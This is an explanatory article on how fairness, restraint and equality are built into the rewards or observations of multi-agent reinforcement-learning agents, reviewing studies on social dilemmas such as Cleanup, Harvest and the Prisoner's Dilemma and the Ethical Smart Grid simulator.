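# Encoding fairness, restraint and other moral values as rewards or observations for reinforcement-learning agents

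## Rewards, observations and the games used to test them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and after each action receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to maximize its total reward. The designer decides what earns a reward. An agent that earns a point for every apple it collects will learn to collect apples. If the designer also wants it to leave some apples for others, they have to build that into the reward, the information the agent acts on, or the rules about what the agent may do.

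Encoding moral values as rewards or observations is a problem in machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can come to behave ethically. For *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work that joins the two fields. They found that research teams rarely use the same test cases, except for situations in which several agents must divide a resource fairly. Much of the experimental work therefore concerns fairness (who gets how much) and restraint (whether the agents leave enough for the resource to renew itself).

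### How an agent learns

The agent learns by repeating the same steps. It receives an observation, which is the information about the environment that the designer makes available to it, and chooses an action. The environment changes and returns a reward, which the agent uses to update its estimate of how good the action was. The agent has to try different actions because the reward measures only how well the chosen action turned out, not which action would have been best.

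The simplest method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell, written Q(s, a), holds an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and chooses well from then on. After each round the agent corrects one cell:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" picks the highest estimate in the new situation's row. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 4, the highest estimate in the new situation is 2, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 5.8, which gives 2.38. Thousands of such corrections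 produce a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions from observations. In larger environments a neural network replaces the table.

The discount factor γ matters for restraint because it lets an agent learn to pass up a reward now for a later gain, provided that gain goes to the same agent. This condition holds when the environment has only one agent.

### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for several learners is the Markov game. The environment is in some state, every agent picks an action, and the combined actions determine, with some chance involved, what the next state is. Each agent then receives its own reward. Usually the agents see only part of the state. In the experiments of Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, five agents moved about a grid, and each saw a 15-by-15 window around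 itself. Agent i tries to maximise

V = E [ Σ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

which is the expected sum of its own discounted rewards, when every agent j draws its actions from a policy πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) based on its observation oⱼ. The reward appears in the sum that the agent maximises. The observation appears only in the policy, as something the agent can use in pursuit of that sum.

Multi-agent learning is harder than single-agent learning for two reasons. First, the other agents are also learning, so an action that worked against their old policies may fail against their new ones. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, treat this non-stationarity as a basic difficulty of the field. Many experimenters accept it and let each agent learn independently, treating the others as part of the environment. Second, agents observe only part of the state, which Du and colleagues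 say increases the amount of experience an agent needs, since it must infer the state from incomplete information.

### Where a moral value can enter

Most designers start with the reward. Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy, usually by having the agent learn from an expert's demonstrations. An intrinsic reward is one that the designer adds to the task's payoff or substitutes for it. For example, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, describes an agent whose reward in a two-player game is the sum of both players' payoffs rather than its own payoff alone.

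A designer can also include a moral value in an agent's observations. In the simulator presented in *Ethical Smart Grid* (Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas, 2023), buildings draw on a common local power supply. There are eight shared observations, which every agent sees, and three private ones. The simulator's documentation, EthicsAI's *The SmartGrid use-case*, lists the shared observations, which include equality among the agents and over-consumption, the energy they use beyond what the local plant supplied. An agent's comfort and battery level are private, on the grounds that nobody wants the neighbours to know how much they consume.

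The remaining route is to limit the actions an agent can take. Hughes and colleagues used such a limit as a measurement tool in one of their games, altering the environment so that some agents could not pick apples where few remained. Those agents held back because they had no alternative, and nothing in their reward would have kept them doing so if the experimenters had lifted the limit.

A designer can encode a moral value in an agent's reward, its observations, or both. The combinations below use equality as the value.

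| | Equality is in the observation | Equality is not in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality is in the reward** | The agent can learn which actions raise equality, and when | The agent has a reason to raise equality but learns more slowly how to do it |
| **Equality is not in the reward** | The agent can react to equality, but only to earn some other reward | Equality plays no part in learning |

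The lower left cell follows directly from the objective above. An agent that manages a household's energy, sees the equality figure and earns reward only for its own comfort may well learn to use the figure to increase that comfort. If low equality tends to come before a shortage, the agent could learn to take energy early whenever equality drops, which is the opposite of what the designer hoped for.

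In the upper right cell, the reward looks noisy to the agent. Suppose a household agent draws the same amount of energy at the same hour on two days. Its reward is high on the day its neighbours have plenty and low on the day they are short. The two days look identical to the agent, so it learns an average reward that fits neither. Du and colleagues describe this drawback of partial observation for rewards in general, not moral rewards in particular. How serious it is in a given case depends on what else the agent can observe. If shortages always come at six in the evening, an agent that observes the time will do nearly as well as one that observes a measure of equality.

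### The Prisoner's Dilemma

To find out whether a value has any effect, experimenters need a situation in which selfish learning goes wrong. They use social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act so. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and in the version that Tennant and colleagues use, the payoffs (first player, second player) are these:

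| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First player defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector gives 2, compared with 1. The literature calls the first motive for defecting greed and the second fear. Defection is therefore the better reply whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 2 each when they could have had 3. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, also require that twice the payoff for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of the two payoffs when only one player defects. Here 6 exceeds 5, so the players cannot do equally well by taking turns exploiting each other.

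Tennant and colleagues let two Q-learning agents play the game 10,000 times in a row. Each agent observes only the previous pair of moves, which gives four possible situations. With two actions available in each, everything an agent has learned fits into eight numbers. Experimenters can therefore check exactly how a given moral reward affects the agent, which is a large part of the game's appeal.

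Matrix games reduce cooperation to a single action. Leibo and colleagues object that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of elementary actions. Whether picking an apple is selfish or generous, for example, depends on how many apples are left, who else is nearby and what the agent does next. Outside matrix games, cooperation also comes in degrees, and agents have to work out how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo and colleagues therefore moved the dilemma into grid worlds where agents walk around. They used the same inequalities to test whether a game counts as a dilemma, but applied them to the payoffs of whole policies.

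### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues use both of the grid games that have become standard. In each, an agent receives a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

Cleanup tests whether agents will actively contribute to a shared resource. Apples grow in a field that gets its water from a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, slowing the growth of apples and stopping it entirely above a certain level. Each episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning gives no reward itself and takes the agent away from the field, where other agents can collect the apples that grow as a result. Each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if every agent stays, no apples grow.

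In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. In the version used by Hughes and colleagues, the chance that an apple reappears at an empty spot in a given time step is 5% with three or more apples close by, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. A patch that agents have picked bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Agents therefore cooperate by sometimes leaving apples unpicked, which makes Harvest the test of restraint. Hughes and colleagues write that it "requires passive abstention rather than active provision". Results for the same value can differ between the two games, since a reward that gets agents to clean the river in the other game may not get them to leave apples alone in Harvest.

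To test whether the two games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues measured their payoffs, since no one can work out the payoffs of a grid game by hand. They forced some agents to cooperate and others to defect, trained them, and compared the average payoffs as the number of cooperators changed. A game counts as a dilemma if full cooperation gives agents a higher payoff than either full defection or cooperating alone among defectors, and if greed or fear (or both) gives them a reason to defect. Both games met these conditions. They are also intertemporal dilemmas, because defectors gain immediately, while the harm they cause comes later and affects everyone.

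Harvest descends from a commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), in which purely self-interested agents learn to collect apples. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy. When a group of agents learned together, they were clumsy for roughly the first 900 episodes and apples stayed plentiful. Once they became good at collecting, stocks collapsed in every episode. At the low point, the group gathered less than half as many apples as it had at the start of training, when the agents moved at random. The lone agent had kept the benefit of every apple it left on the tree, but in a group that benefit goes to whichever agent arrives next.

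### Measuring the outcome

An individual agent's reward is a poor measure of how well the group is doing, so experimenters compute separate measures for the group. Collective return is the total reward of all the agents, often divided by the length of the episode. It measures how much the group produced, but not how the reward was distributed among the agents.

The usual measure of equality is the Gini coefficient. It is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, divided by twice the number of agents times the total amount they have. It is 0 when every agent has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. Perolat and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues both report 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a higher score means more equality.

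The Hoover index is simpler. It is the share of the total that would have to be transferred between agents to make them all equal, and it equals the sum of each agent's distance from the average divided by twice the total. For example, if three households have comfort scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total is 1.8 and the average is 0.6. Moving 0.3 from the first household to the third would make all three equal, so the index is 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17. The Gini coefficient for the same households is 2.4/10.8, or about 0.22.

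A transfer can change one index but not the other. If the middle household gives 0.1 of comfort to the worst-off one, the three comforts become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The Gini coefficient falls to about 0.19, but the Hoover index stays the same because the amount above the average is still 0.3. An agent whose reward depends on the Hoover index would earn nothing for that transfer, even though most people would say it made the outcome fairer. Both indices are also unaffected by the overall level of comfort. Comforts of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 give exactly the same values as the original three, which is one reason to consider equality together with collective return.

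The measures can rank the same outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma differently. Tennant and colleagues use a two-player relative of the Gini measure, which gives both mutual cooperation and mutual defection a perfect score of 1 and one-sided exploitation a score of 0.4. Collective return, however, is higher under exploitation (5) than under mutual defection (4). Tennant and colleagues also track the lower of the two payoffs, which is 3 under mutual cooperation, 2 under mutual defection and 1 under exploitation.

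Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that strips the map at a steady pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100, and one that collects evenly over all 1,000 steps scores about 500. Sustainability measures timing, so a good score does not prove that anyone held back. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from play for 25 steps. After the collapse, sustainability and collective return both recovered, largely because the agents had learned to shoot one another, which left fewer of them picking apples at any one time. When the experimenters switched the beam off, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

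Researchers hold four main views on what form a moral value should take in these agents. Hughes and colleagues and Tennant and colleagues make it a private motive of each agent, such as inequity aversion, which lowers an agent's reward when it gets less or more than the others. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) scores the group as a whole and rewards each agent for what it adds to that score. Others treat the value as a rule or an objective that comes before the task, including Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who train agents on several objectives at once, and researchers who work with constrained learning. A smaller group draws on virtue ethics and wants agents to acquire the value as a habit or learn it from others, but it accounts for only four of the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues classify.

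## The value as each agent's own motive

A designer who wants agents to share can make that value part of each agent's own reward, alongside the apples or the energy. Each agent then learns independently.

Part of the case for this approach comes from human behaviour. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) reviewed experiments from several countries. Most offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, almost none were below 20%, and responders often refused low offers. The pattern held in Indonesia with stakes equal to three months' income. Hughes and colleagues want to find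 out which individual preferences allow human groups to cooperate, and whether artificial agents with the same preferences would also cooperate.

Giving each agent its own motive also has practical advantages over rewarding every agent with the group's total. Under a group total, an agent that does something useful and one that gets in the way receive the same reward, and Du and colleagues point out that neither can tell whose action earned it. Hughes and colleagues add that this gets worse as the group grows, that privacy may rule out collecting everyone's rewards, and that agents trained on a group total adapt too closely to their particular partners. With a private motive, no central authority has to compute a score for the group, but each agent still has to know what the others earn, so some of the privacy problem remains.

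### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula in which a player compares its own payoff with everyone else's and loses something for each gap. For player i in a group of n, with payoff xᵢ, the utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players j. The first sum adds up how far the others are ahead of player i, and the second how far they are behind. The weight α (unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning) sets the cost of being behind, and β sets the cost of being ahead. Hughes and colleagues call the two terms envy and guilt, and an "envious" or "guilty" agent below is simply one with that term in its reward. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalty from growing with the size of the group. Inequality among the other players doesn't count at all.

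Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. In a two-player game, a player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, they would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α, which measures envy. A player with α = 4 who is behind is willing to give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player $1.25.

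The formula changes the Prisoner's Dilemma as follows. The entries are the first player's utility:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 | 1 − 3α |
| **First player defects** | 4 − 3β | 2 |

Defecting against a cooperator puts the defector 3 points ahead, so guilt reduces the defector's payoff from 4 to 4 − 3β. Cooperation is the better reply when 4 − 3β < 3, or β > 1/3. Fehr and Schmidt estimate from ultimatum offers that about 40% of people have a β above 0.5.

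Envy, unlike guilt, makes defection more attractive. A player who cooperates with a defector ends up 3 points behind and gets 1 − 3α, compared with 2 for defecting, so defection is the better reply even without envy. If both players have a β above 1/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, because neither player can gain by being the only one to switch. If only one player has enough guilt, mutual defection is the only stable outcome.

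Which of the two outcomes a pair reaches depends on what each player expects of the other. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. Comparing the two rows of the table shows that cooperation is the better choice when

p > (1 + 3α) / (3α + 3β)

With β = 0.6, p has to exceed 56% if there is no envy (α = 0), 78% if α is also 0.6, and 94% if α = 4. Whenever envy is at least as strong as guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt assume it is in people, the threshold is above 50%. Because learning agents usually start by choosing at random, and so cooperate about half the time, copying human preferences faithfully would push them toward defection at the start of training. A designer can instead give agents guilt without envy.

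Envy can help sustain cooperation when players can punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt looked at public good games, in which players contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. Without punishment, 73% of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which subjects could pay to reduce one another's payoffs, about 80% contributed everything. An envious player's threat to punish is credible because the player is willing to pay to bring a free rider's payoff down. Fehr and Schmidt prove that one such player can be enough to keep a group of selfish players contributing, if that player also feels enough guilt to want to contribute.

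### Inequity aversion in longer games

The formula assumes that everyone gets paid at the same moment. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect apples at different times, and an agent that eats one is briefly "ahead" of all the others even if they ate theirs a second ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The total for agent j at time t is

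eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a further setting that controls how fast past rewards fade. The agent's reward is then its own payoff at that step minus the envy and guilt terms, calculated from these totals instead of the raw payoffs.

Comparing smoothed totals distinguishes agents that take turns from an agent that takes everything. With γλ = 0.9, for example, if two agents eat apples on alternate steps, their totals settle near 5 and differ by about 0.5. If one agent eats an apple at every step and the other eats none, the totals approach 10 and 0.

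Smoothing also changes the effect of the weights, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps and an agent that is ahead is penalized for it at each one. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With γλ at 0.9, one apple contributes 10 to the total over time, so an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses about 0.5 for each apple it eats. This β therefore can't be compared directly with the threshold of 1/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

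The experiments used groups of five agents, each trained separately with A3C, a standard method for training neural networks to choose actions. Purely selfish agents failed to reach a good outcome in either game. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a high collective return. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others to eat, and agents learn this quickly by trial and error. Envy did not help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine the others, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

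In Harvest the result was reversed. Giving all five agents guilt produced only a small improvement, while envy produced a much larger one, even when only one of the five agents had it. Agents in both games can fire a beam that costs the user 1 and the target 50. The envious agent used it on those who were taking more, and they learned to hold back. Fehr and Schmidt's theory makes this easier to understand. In their public good game, a lone enforcer with α = 5 in a group of five would be willing to punish if taking a point from someone cost less than about 0.21 points. In Harvest it costs 0.02. (The comparison is loose, since Harvest is a far more complicated game and their enforcer needs guilt as well.)

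Getting restraint this way wastes a lot of reward. Each fine destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide, and Hughes and colleagues write that "huge amounts of collective resource are lost to fines". The envious groups therefore look much better when judged by the number of apples eaten than by their collective return.

To find out why inequity aversion helps, the researchers delayed the envy or guilt signal until some time after the inequality that caused it. The benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. They explain that an agent has trouble connecting the apples it takes now with a shortage much later. Pulling ahead of the others happens at the same time as overharvesting, so a penalty for it gives early warning. The delay experiment supports this explanation, but it also suggests a limit. An agent trained this way may have learned only that being ahead brings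 a penalty, and inequality is not a reliable sign that a resource is in trouble, since five agents that strip an orchard at exactly the same rate receive no envy or guilt penalty.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms separately in small games with two agents in separate rooms. In one, the first agent has all the apples and can press a button that sends the uneaten ones to the other agent. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another, envious agents with fewer apples than the other agent levelled down by pressing a button that removed the other's uneaten apples but gave them none.

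The main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that guilty agents are "quite exploitable". Guilt worked in Cleanup only when guilty agents made up a large part of the group. A guilty agent's reward gives it no reason to stop cleaning when a selfish agent takes advantage of it.

### Social value orientation

Inequity aversion always treats equal shares as the ideal. Psychologists also measure how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others, which they call social value orientation, and here the preferred split can vary from person to person. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward. They describe the current split as an angle:

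θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets the same as the average of the others, and 90° when the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is its own payoff minus a weight w times the distance between the target and actual angles.

Like an equality index, the angle ignores the overall level of reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give 45°. Exploiting the other player gives 14° and being exploited gives 76°, so an agent with a target of 45° receives the same penalty in either case. An agent with a target of 0° is slightly worse than selfish, because under this formula it loses reward whenever the others earn anything.

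McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. The table gives average collective return and equality (1 is perfect equality) for populations in which all the agents had the same target:

| Target of every agent | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
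|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (individualist) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° (altruist) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The altruists earned by far the most in both games, but a small number of agents received most of the reward. Each agent aimed for the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, so most specialised in supporting the group and a few ended up collecting the apples. Populations with a mixture of targets averaging 75° avoided much of this inequality, reaching a return of 1,939 and an equality of 0.87 in Cleanup.

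The 45° populations, the most relevant to encoding fairness, earned practically nothing in Cleanup. Equal rewards satisfy their target however small the rewards are, so the intrinsic reward gives the group little reason to start cleaning. However, McKee and colleagues tuned the weight w only on altruistic populations, and a different weight might have suited the 45° agents better.

The motive affected individual behaviour in the expected direction. In one successful mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, stayed farther from others while harvesting, and cleaned more of the river. They also tended to go to the river while there were still apples to pick. Overall, though, the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

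### Who contributed?

Envy, guilt and the reward angle all compare what agents have received, so they treat two agents that have each eaten six apples identically, even if one spent half the episode cleaning the river while the other waited in the orchard. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that these measures omit each agent's part in creating the conditions that made the rewards possible.

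To solve this, they multiply each other agent's smoothed reward by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of that agent's impact on the environment before making the comparison. To estimate this impact, an agent trains a neural network to predict the main features of its next observation from its previous observation and everyone's actions. It then repeats the prediction without agent j. The more the two predictions differ, the greater j's estimated impact. Cleaning the river, for example, has a much greater impact than walking across the field.

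Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 10, and the cleaner and the idler have 6 each. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the gap is 4 in both cases. If the cleaner's impact is 1 and the idler's is 0.2, the gap is still 4 for the cleaner but rises to 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 for the idler. The agent's guilt penalty is therefore larger for being ahead of the idler than for being ahead of the cleaner. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi intend this, and describe it as taking social responsibility for those who contribute less. But most people would probably say that the cleaner has the better claim to a larger share, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. The formula also makes free riders less likely to attract envy. An idler with 20 would count as having only 4, so an agent with 10 would have no reason to fine it.

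The method nevertheless did well in their experiments. In Cleanup, agents collected a total reward of 663, compared with 432 for ordinary inequity aversion and 484 for selfish agents. In Harvest, the figures were 686, 495 and 622. The Cleanup result is based on 15 runs and the Harvest result on five, and when they trained the Harvest agents with a different algorithm, the methods performed almost equally well. The weighting also increases guilt overall, since an agent is penalized even when everyone has earned the same. Both methods used a β of 0.05 without tuning, so some of the improvement could come from a stronger penalty. The method also didn't divide the work evenly. In the trained Cleanup group they examined, one agent cleaned the river and picked apples on its way back while the others stayed in the field.

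In these figures, inequity aversion also did worse than plain selfishness in both games. The Harvest result is not so surprising, since the agents had guilt rather than envy, and Hughes and colleagues had already found guilt weak in that game. The Cleanup result is more surprising, because guilt is supposed to work there. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi used the same number of agents and the same β in Cleanup as Hughes and colleagues, but a different learning algorithm, PPO. The success of guilt in Cleanup may therefore depend on details of training unrelated to fairness.

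### Combining altruism and fairness

Guilt only makes an agent care about the others when it is ahead of them. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a concern for equality with straightforward altruism, so that an agent gains whenever others do. For two agents with positive rewards, the utility is

u = [ s · own^ρ + (1 − s) · other^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

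Here s is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ sets how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more, so an uneven split is worth less than an even one with the same total.

Applying the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how it differs from inequity aversion. With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the settings Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and exploiting one is worth 1.58. Cooperating with a defector is worth 2.74, and mutual defection is worth 2. Cooperation is the better reply to either move, so mutual defection is no longer stable. The altruistic part of the formula causes this, because even an agent that loses out counts the other's payoff of 4 as a gain. However, such an agent will cooperate with a defector indefinitely.

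In the longer games, Wei and colleagues apply the formula to each agent's expected total future reward instead of its past rewards. They tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the combined method, compared with two of ten with inequity aversion. With selfish agents, or agents that received the average of both rewards, one agent always cleaned alone. The average reward per step was 0.31 for the combined method, 0.14 for inequity aversion, 0.18 for the shared average and 0.12 for selfish agents. The combined method also had the highest equality, at 0.77, compared with 0.60 for inequity aversion. Its advantage was smaller in the normal version of the game, where both agents cleaned in six of ten runs compared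 with three.

They then varied the two preferences separately. More altruism led to more cleaning, but at very high levels of altruism equality collapsed, much as it had in McKee and colleagues' altruistic populations. A stronger preference for equality spread the rewards and the work more evenly but had little effect on the total amount of cleaning.

Their evidence on restraint is weaker. In Harvest, the combined method scored 0.72, compared with 0.43 for inequity aversion and 0.49 for selfish agents, but these figures all come from a single random seed. Equality was high for every method and highest, at 0.99, for the selfish agents, who had emptied the map together. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and an extreme value of −10 helped somewhat but did not stop the overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues had also found that guilt does little in Harvest,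 so two studies suggest that a dislike of being ahead is a poor substitute for restraint. These agents tended not to punish free riders, whereas the envious agents had succeeded by doing so. Two agents are a very small group, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other agents' rewards become noise when an agent's own actions have little effect on them.

### Five moral rewards compared

So far each reward has modelled a social preference that psychologists or economists find in people. Tennant and colleagues start from moral philosophy instead. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they replace an agent's payoff with one of five moral rewards:

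- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The deontological reward is based on a duty not to betray a cooperator. The agent loses 5 if it defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0.
- The equality reward is the two-player relative of the Gini measure described earlier, 1 − |own − other| / (own + other).
- The kindness reward is 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other player does.
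- The mixed reward is half equality and half kindness, with kindness rescaled to a maximum of 1.

These are the values they give in a single round:

| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Deontological** | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| **Equality** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
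| **Kindness** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mixed** | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Under the utilitarian, kindness and mixed rewards, cooperation is always the better move. The equality reward favours matching the other player's move, so mutual defection is as good as mutual cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt's formula avoids this tie because it keeps the player's own payoff and subtracts penalties from it. A guilty agent can still get stuck in mutual defection, but its reward would rise from 2 to 3 if both players switched to cooperation.

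Tennant and colleagues paired every type of agent with every other type and with a selfish agent, and ran each pairing 100 times. By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with one another. The selfish agent always defected, and exploited all four in every run. The equality agent was the only moral agent that the selfish one could not exploit, because it learned to defect back. But two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs, and an equality agent exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. It did so because it learned slowly. Its reward favours cooperating with a cooperator, and in longer training runs it gradually came to do so.

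The deontological agent's steady cooperation with the selfish player probably reflects how the program breaks ties. The duty applies only after the other player has cooperated, so against a player that always defects, cooperating and defecting both earn 0. Since all the agent's estimates start at 0 and this reward is never positive, the two moves stay exactly tied however long training lasts. A different tie-breaking rule could have produced an agent that defects in return.

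The pairs also played two other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points and mutual defection gives each only 1, the worst possible result for both. Two equality agents still ended in mutual defection in 40% of runs, more often than an equality agent paired with a selfish one. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points and mutual defection gives each 2, two equality agents both defected in 48% of runs. Overall, the equality reward produced less equality than the other four moral rewards, three of which don't include equality.

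Adding kindness to equality stopped the needless defection but removed the protection against selfish players. The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent, and only a very heavy weight on equality made it more defensive. This is because cooperating with a defector earns the mixed agent 0.7, while defecting back earns it 0.5 (see the table). The kindness agent has even less reason to change, because its reward stays at the maximum of 5 while a selfish partner takes 4 points a round and leaves it with 1.

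## The value as a measure of how the whole group is doing

Fairness and restraint are properties of an outcome. A street's households can be equally or unequally comfortable, and a shared supply can last or run short, whatever each agent's motives were. The designer should therefore choose a number that measures the outcome and reward each agent for its part in it. Designers who use guilt or kindness instead influence how each agent treats the others and hope that a fair result will follow.

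One argument for this approach is that private motives such as envy and guilt don't respond to some failures. If agents strip an orchard at the same rate, neither motive is triggered, but a measure of how far the group has overdrawn its supply would register the damage at once. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) makes a related criticism of methods for social dilemmas. They raise the group's total reward, but a higher total can go to one agent.

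A group measure is also easier to change and to argue about than a set of feelings. Chaput and colleagues expect a society's values to shift over time, and want agents that can keep learning when they do. Chaput (2022), in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, adds that AI experts should not choose a definition of fairness by themselves, because cultures define it differently and the people affected have a stake in the choice. (Chaput also concedes that a formula is hard for outsiders to read, and goes on to replace the formulas with explicit rules.)

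The approach brings back the two problems that private motives were meant to reduce. It requires collecting data from every agent and working out how much credit each one deserves, which is harder than it looks.

### A neighbourhood with its own power plant

The Ethical Smart Grid simulator is the most fully documented example of this approach. Each agent manages the energy of one building. A local source, such as a small hydroelectric plant, produces a limited amount of energy every hour for all the buildings to share. Each building also has a solar panel and a battery, and can draw unlimited energy from the national grid, which uses more polluting sources.

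Chaput chose the energy-grid setting over the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. Philosophers designed those dilemmas to bring out distinctions such as that between killing and letting die, so they are poorly suited to training agents in everyday behaviour. In an energy grid, some hours force a choice between values and others are easy, though even in an easy hour an agent should not take more than it needs.

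The buildings differ greatly in size. Their hourly needs come from a public dataset of energy use, for buildings in Anchorage, Alaska:

| Building | Number in the small group | Number in the large group | Most energy per action in one hour | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Household** | 20 | 80 | 2,500 Wh | 500 Wh |
| **Office** | 5 | 19 | 14,100 Wh | 2,500 Wh |
| **School** | 1 | 1 | 205,000 Wh | 10,000 Wh |

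In the small group of 26, the school can draw more than all the other buildings put together.

Every hour, each agent sets six quantities: how much energy to consume from the local plant, how much to consume from its battery, how much of the plant's energy to store, how much stored energy to give back to the shared supply, how much to buy from the national grid, and how much to sell to it. An agent can do all six in the same hour. It could also fill its battery at night and give some of that energy back at the evening peak.

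The simulator's four moral values come from research on what policymakers should consider when they plan such grids. EthicsAI rewrote them from the point of view of a building's inhabitants:

- **Security of supply:** improving one's own comfort is moral.
- **Affordability:** paying too much for energy is immoral.
- **Inclusiveness:** making comfort more equal across the buildings is moral.
- **Environmental sustainability:** avoiding trade with the national grid is moral.

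When local energy runs short, these values conflict. A household that takes all it needs may leave less for its neighbours. If it buys energy instead, it spends money and uses the national grid, and if it does neither, its inhabitants don't have enough energy. The simulation keeps energy scarce most of the time, so the agents often face this choice.

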